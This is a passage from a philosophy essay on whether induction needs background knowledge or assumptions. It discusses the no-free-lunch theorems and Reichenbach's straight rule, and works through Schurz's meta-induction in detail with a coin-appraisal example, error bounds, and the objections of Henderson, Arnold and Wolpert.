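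The guarantee itself assumes that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. If forgers change their methods after the dealer collects the examples, the guarantee no longer applies. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise distinguishes a justification relative to a model from an absolute one, which no model has. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that anyone who defends a model by citing earlier inductions will also have to defend the assumptions behind those inductions. They conclude that this leaves the original problem of induction unsolved.

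### Knowledge or only an assumption?

These results are the best evidence so far for the assumption reading, that induction can't begin without some assumption. The raven examples left open whether the need for a prior came only from the Bayesian framework, but the no-free-lunch theorem applies to any fixed rule for drawing conclusions from data, Bayesian or not. Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that reasoning alone cannot establish that a rule which fits the examples will also fit new cases. He concluded that anyone who uses such a rule is relying on "an assumption about the physical universe".

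A learner can have a bias without believing anything, so "assumption" may be too strong a word. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences with untrained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, whose internal settings were random. These networks produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones, and they could continue simple sequences better than chance. Their bias came from their design and worked much like the habit that Hume thought people rely on.

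Engineers designed the networks using their knowledge of what had worked before, which may explain how the networks came to have a useful bias. But the networks would have predicted just as well if the same design had come about by accident. The dealer who assumes that only one feature matters will likewise label the untested coins correctly if the assumption is true, even if it was only a lucky guess.

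So the results don't support the knowledge reading, which says that a learner must also know or have justification for what it assumes. Knowledge helps a learner choose a bias that fits. If an agent knows that a coin is fair, it should give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, even after ten heads in a row. If it knows that someone chose the mix of balls in an urn at random, with every proportion equally likely, it should give white a probability of 11/12 on the next draw after drawing ten white balls. An agent that knows neither can still choose a prior and learn from what it sees, but it can't show in advance that it chose well.

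## Following forecasters by their record: meta-induction

Even if we can't show in advance that a way of learning will succeed, we might be able to show that no other way would do better. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried this for induction in the 1930s. He accepted Hume's argument but thought induction could have a weaker kind of justification. He compared using induction to operating on a gravely ill patient. The doctor doesn't know whether the operation will work but knows that nothing else could, which is reason enough to operate.

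### Reichenbach's argument

Reichenbach defended the *straight rule*, which predicts that an event will keep occurring about as often as it has so far. If 90 of 100 coins were genuine, the rule predicts that about 90% of a longer series will be. He held that the aim of induction is to find the share that a series eventually settles down to. If the share does settle down, the rule's predictions will in time come as close to it as anyone likes. If it never does, there is nothing to find and every method fails, so the straight rule succeeds if any method does.

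Huber defends this approach in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*. The modern form of Hume's argument assumes that justifying induction means showing that it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. Huber replies that a rule is always justified relative to some end. Not smoking, for example, is justified for someone who wants to avoid lung cancer. According to Huber, a deductive argument can show that induction serves a different end from the one Hume's argument assumes.

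Reichenbach's own version has serious gaps. Many other rules converge on the same share in the long run, including Carnap's rules for any finite λ and a rule that makes absurd predictions about the first million coins before switching to the straight rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people need induction to work in the short run, which the argument barely addresses.

A series can also be predictable even if the share of each outcome never settles down. Suppose a dealer sees one genuine coin, then two forged, four genuine, eight forged, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of genuine coins keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Someone who spotted the pattern could still predict every coin, and a clairvoyant could do so even if there were no pattern.

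Reichenbach answered that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's record and expect it to continue. But this reasoner uses induction to judge a method of prediction, while the straight rule was supposed to predict the events themselves. Gerhard Schurz calls induction about events *object-induction* and induction about the success of methods *meta-induction*, and he looks for a guarantee only for meta-induction.

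### Three appraisers and four coins

One of Schurz's methods, which Sterkenburg sets out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, works as follows:

1. Collect a forecast from every forecaster. In the first round, predict their plain average.
2. When the outcome becomes known, add each forecaster's error to that forecaster's running total, and do the same for the method's own error.
3. Give each forecaster a weight equal to the method's total error minus the forecaster's. Forecasters who haven't beaten the method get no weight.
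4. Predict the weighted average of the next forecasts, and repeat.

Suppose the appraisers Dev, Eva and Finn each state the probability that a coin is forged, and a laboratory then finds out whether it is. Finn is anti-reliable, but the dealer knows nothing about the appraisers or about how common forgeries are.

| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
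| Laboratory result | forged | genuine | forged | genuine | |
| Dev | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Eva | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Finn | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Dealer | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

On the first coin, the dealer's error is 0.25, Dev's is 0.04, Eva's is 0.16 and Finn's is 0.81. Dev's error is 0.21 lower than the dealer's and Eva's is 0.09 lower, so Dev gets 70% of the weight, Eva gets 30% and Finn gets none. The dealer's next forecast is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26.

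After the second coin, Eva's total error is slightly higher than the dealer's, so the dealer relies on Dev alone for the third coin, and Dev makes a mistake. Eva then leads the dealer by 0.48 and Dev leads the dealer by 0.24, so Eva gets about two thirds of the weight for the fourth coin. Over the four coins, the dealer does worse than Eva and slightly worse than someone who always answered 0.5.

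The dealer ignores Finn, but an agent that knew Finn's reliability would reverse Finn's forecasts. The dealer can fix this by adding an imaginary fourth forecaster whose probability is always one minus Finn's. If Finn keeps answering 0.1 or 0.9 and is wrong nine times out of ten, Finn's average error will be 0.73 and the imaginary forecaster's will be 0.09.

### How far the method can fall behind

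With *K* forecasters and *n* rounds, Sterkenburg gives this limit on the method's average error:

method's average error ≤ best forecaster's average error + √(*K*/*n*)

For three forecasters, the last term is 0.87 after four coins, 0.1 after 300 and 0.01 after 30,000. In the example, the dealer trails Eva by only 0.11.

The proof uses the fact that the squared error of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squared errors. A forecaster's lead is the amount by which it is ahead of the dealer, or zero if it is behind. The weights are proportional to the leads, so if we multiply each forecaster's gain on the dealer in a round by its existing lead, the products add up to at most zero. Since no error is larger than 1, the sum of the squared leads therefore grows by at most 1 per forecaster per round. After *n* rounds the sum is at most *Kn*, so no lead exceeds √(*Kn*).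 Dividing by *n* gives the limit of √(*K*/*n*) per round.

The proof does not depend on how the outcomes arise. The limit holds if the best forecaster keeps changing, if forgers change their methods every week, and even if an enemy who knows the dealer's forecasts chooses each coin to make those forecasts as bad as possible.

The dealer must be free to give probabilities, however. Suppose one appraiser calls every coin forged and another calls every coin genuine. A dealer who could only answer "forged" or "genuine" might be wrong every time, although one of the appraisers must be right at least half the time. Copying whichever forecaster currently leads can fail in the same way if the lead keeps changing at the wrong moment. For yes-or-no questions, Schurz suggests using a group of meta-inductivists whose individual answers together approximate the right average.

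More elaborate weightings have tighter bounds. For squared error, the method's average error can stay within (ln *K*)/*n* of the best forecaster's. With three forecasters, its total error then exceeds the best one's by at most about 1.1, however many coins there are.

The guarantee limits how much knowing the base rate can help a dealer who learns the outcomes. Suppose the dealer adds 21 imaginary forecasters who each give the same answer every time: 0, 0.05, and so on up to 1. If 5% of the coins are forged, the forecaster who always says 0.05 has an average error of 0.0475, the same as an agent that knew the base rate and ignored every appraiser. With only these 21 forecasters, the dealer's average error over 1,000 coins would be at most about 0.003 higher than that agent's. Over ten coins, the guarantee allows a gap of 0.3, so knowing the base rate could still make a large difference.

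The guarantee is only that the dealer will do nearly as well as the best available forecaster. If every appraiser gave the same forecasts as Finn, the dealer's forecasts would be just as bad, with an average error of 0.73. Adding a forecaster who always says 0.5 would bring the dealer's long-run average error down to about 0.25 at worst, which is no better than having no opinion.

### A prior that doesn't have to be right

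Bayes' rule gives a similar guarantee for the logarithmic score. Suppose an agent treats each of *K* forecasters as a hypothesis and gives them equal prior probabilities. It then assigns any series of outcomes the average of the forecasters' probabilities, which is at least 1/*K* of the best forecaster's. The total penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the series, so the agent's penalty exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln *K*.

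The guarantee holds even if every forecaster is wrong, whereas people usually defend such a prior by supposing that one of the forecasters has the right probabilities. Sterkenburg explains that equal starting weights are reasonable because they give the best single guarantee against every forecaster. If a forecaster starts with a smaller weight *w*, the limit relative to that forecaster rises to ln(1/*w*). So although the starting weights look like a prior, choosing them badly only delays the method's success.

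### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

Schurz uses this guarantee to defend ordinary induction in two steps. First, mathematics shows that meta-induction is the best policy for choosing among available methods. Second, object-induction has so far predicted better than its rivals, such as astrology, so meta-induction now favours it. Schurz denies that this is circular, because his justification for relying on past success is mathematical and doesn't depend on induction's past success.

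The straight rule is only one of many inductive rules, so it is hard to say which method has been so successful. Sterkenburg suggests comparing science as a whole with unscientific alternatives, such as horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues. In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) raises further problems for the claim that meta-induction selects object-induction in our world.

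Even if science has the best record, a meta-inductivist might not make the same predictions. Suppose science has 50 times the weight of each of 100 rivals. Together the rivals have twice the weight of science, and if they all make the opposite prediction, so will the meta-inductivist. Sterkenburg concludes that Schurz needs the stronger premise that science has outperformed its rivals by enough to have nearly all the weight. He adds that the argument would then justify following science only for now, because science's record could get worse. He still considers this an important result, since people have to decide now whether to trust science.

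Leah Henderson argues in *Crossing Levels* that Schurz's argument doesn't justify even the next scientific prediction. Someone who predicts by tossing a coin may happen to agree with a careful scientist, but this doesn't justify tossing coins. Meta-induction does well because it can draw on whichever methods succeed, whereas object-induction does well, if it does, because the world is regular in certain ways. The mathematics gives no reason to expect those regularities to continue. Schurz replied that his argument needs a much weaker connection between the two methods than Henderson supposed.

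Henderson's objection to justifying object-induction as a method is convincing, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what to predict. If meta-induction is the best policy and it gives nearly all its weight to science, that person has a reason to make the scientific prediction, whatever explains the success of science.

A grue-like forecaster, who has agreed with science about every emerald so far but predicts blue for the next one, causes more trouble. It has the same record as science, so both get the same weight. If these are the only two forecasters, the meta-inductivist gives green a probability of 0.5. Schurz answers partly that nobody actually uses such methods, so they are not among the available forecasters. This is true, but it rules them out because of what people happen to do, not because of their record.

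### Too many forecasters

The guarantee also depends on how many forecasters there are. Suppose the dealer adds one imaginary forecaster for every possible series of 20 coins, about a million. One of them will be right about every coin. But before each coin, half of those with any given record say "forged" and half say "genuine", so the dealer always answers 0.5 and has an average error of 0.25. More coins would not help, because the number of possible series doubles with each coin and (ln *K*)/*n* stays at about 0.69.

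Eckhart Arnold objected that meta-induction therefore can't be the best policy when there are infinitely many methods. One possible reply is that people only ever compare a limited number of methods. But *The Metainductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg 2022), a follow-up to the earlier paper, argues that Schurz needs a guarantee that still holds as new methods keep appearing. A method that is best among today's forecasters may not be best once someone invents another.

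Schurz answered both in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022). He extended the guarantee to a growing number of methods, provided that the number grows less than exponentially. This is a mild restriction for people, who can't keep track of a pool that doubles every day. He also extended the guarantee to sequences of methods, in which a forecaster follows one method for a while and then another. If the switches are rare enough, the meta-inductivist can do nearly as well as the best such sequence without scoring each one separately. This covers forecasters who switch from "green" to "blue", so if emeralds did change colour, the meta-inductivist would eventually catch up, although the guarantee gives no reason to expect green before the change.

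Giving forecasters unequal starting weights allows an even larger pool. Solomonoff's method can be seen as combining every forecaster that a computer program could imitate. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), the method's total logarithmic penalty on any series of outcomes exceeds each forecaster's by at most a fixed amount, which rises by about 69 for every 100 extra bits in the program needed to imitate that forecaster. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so this guarantee isn't available to real forecasters.

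### Schurz and the no-free-lunch theorem

If all learners do equally well on average over every possible situation, it is unclear how meta-induction can be better than any other method. Schurz replies that this average depends on giving every possible sequence of events the same weight. With that prior, the endless sequences on which meta-induction beats a rival method in the long run have a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the average. But there are infinitely many of them, and they include the sequences on which intelligent prediction can succeed. Schurz sees no reason to rule them out from the start.

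He admits that meta-induction can do worse than the best forecaster in the short run, while it is learning. He argues that this small shortfall is worth accepting for a method that does well when events are regular and avoids heavy losses when they aren't.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that the theorems concern only equal weighting. For any two learning algorithms, there are, loosely speaking, "as many priors" that favour one as favour the other. Schurz responds that counting all priors equally brings back the same assumption at a higher level. For example, there are eight ways to label the dealer's three untested kinds of coin, and averaging over every possible prior gives each labelling a probability of 1/8, just as equal weighting does.

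Both sides can be right about the mathematics. The guarantee compares the dealer with forecasters whose predictions the dealer can see, and it holds for each sequence separately, however anyone weights the sequences. If all sequences are equally probable, no forecaster can expect a squared error below 0.25, and a dealer whose pool includes someone who always predicts 0.5 will come close to that error. Schurz can therefore accept the theorem and still recommend meta-induction. But he can't use the guarantee to show that any forecaster will do well in the actual world, and he doesn't claim to.

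### What the method needs

Meta-induction is a form of outcome-based updating, so it can't start until outcomes become known. A dealer who hears only reports about a single coin has nothing to score them against. Revealed outcomes also separate an honest appraiser from a consistent liar, since the two get opposite scores even if their reports are identical. But if the laboratory is wrong, the dealer will learn to predict its results instead of the truth. People who trust prophecy may likewise disagree with scientists about which past prophecies came true, and the two groups would then score the forecasters differently.

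The forecasts must also be comparable. In the basic method, every forecaster answers the same questions, in time for the dealer to use the answers, and the dealer scores them all by the same rule. Otherwise, an appraiser who judges only easy coins could seem better than one who judges every coin. The choice of scoring rule also matters, because a forecaster who is usually right but sometimes confidently wrong may do well under one rule and badly under another.

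How much of this counts as background knowledge depends on what the claim about induction means. On the relevance reading, what an observation supports depends on the agent's other beliefs. The meta-inductivist needs no beliefs about how coins are related, but the effect of an outcome still depends on what the forecasters predict. If the most successful forecasters expect a forgery after every run of genuine coins, another genuine coin can make the meta-inductivist expect a forgery next. The claim therefore holds in a modified form, with the available forecasts in place of the agent's beliefs.

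Meta-induction is a counterexample to the assumption reading if induction only has to do nearly as well as the best available forecaster. It guarantees the dealer this much without any assumption about future coins. The dealer does have to assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, and an assumption about how the evidence arises counts as background knowledge in the broad sense. To conclude that the next forecast will probably be *accurate*, the dealer must also assume that at least one forecaster with a good record will keep doing well. The method also relies on the forecasters for its predictions, and each forecaster who generalises from past coins has some bias, even if the dealer doesn't share it.

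The knowledge reading fares worst, because the dealer needs to know the forecasts and the outcomes but not the base rate, the appraisers' reliability or any law of nature. A defender of this reading could reply that even recognising an outcome takes earlier knowledge, as von Sydow and colleagues say of pregnancy. That would show that the dealer needs some knowledge to read the laboratory's results, but not that the dealer must know anything about which appraiser to trust.
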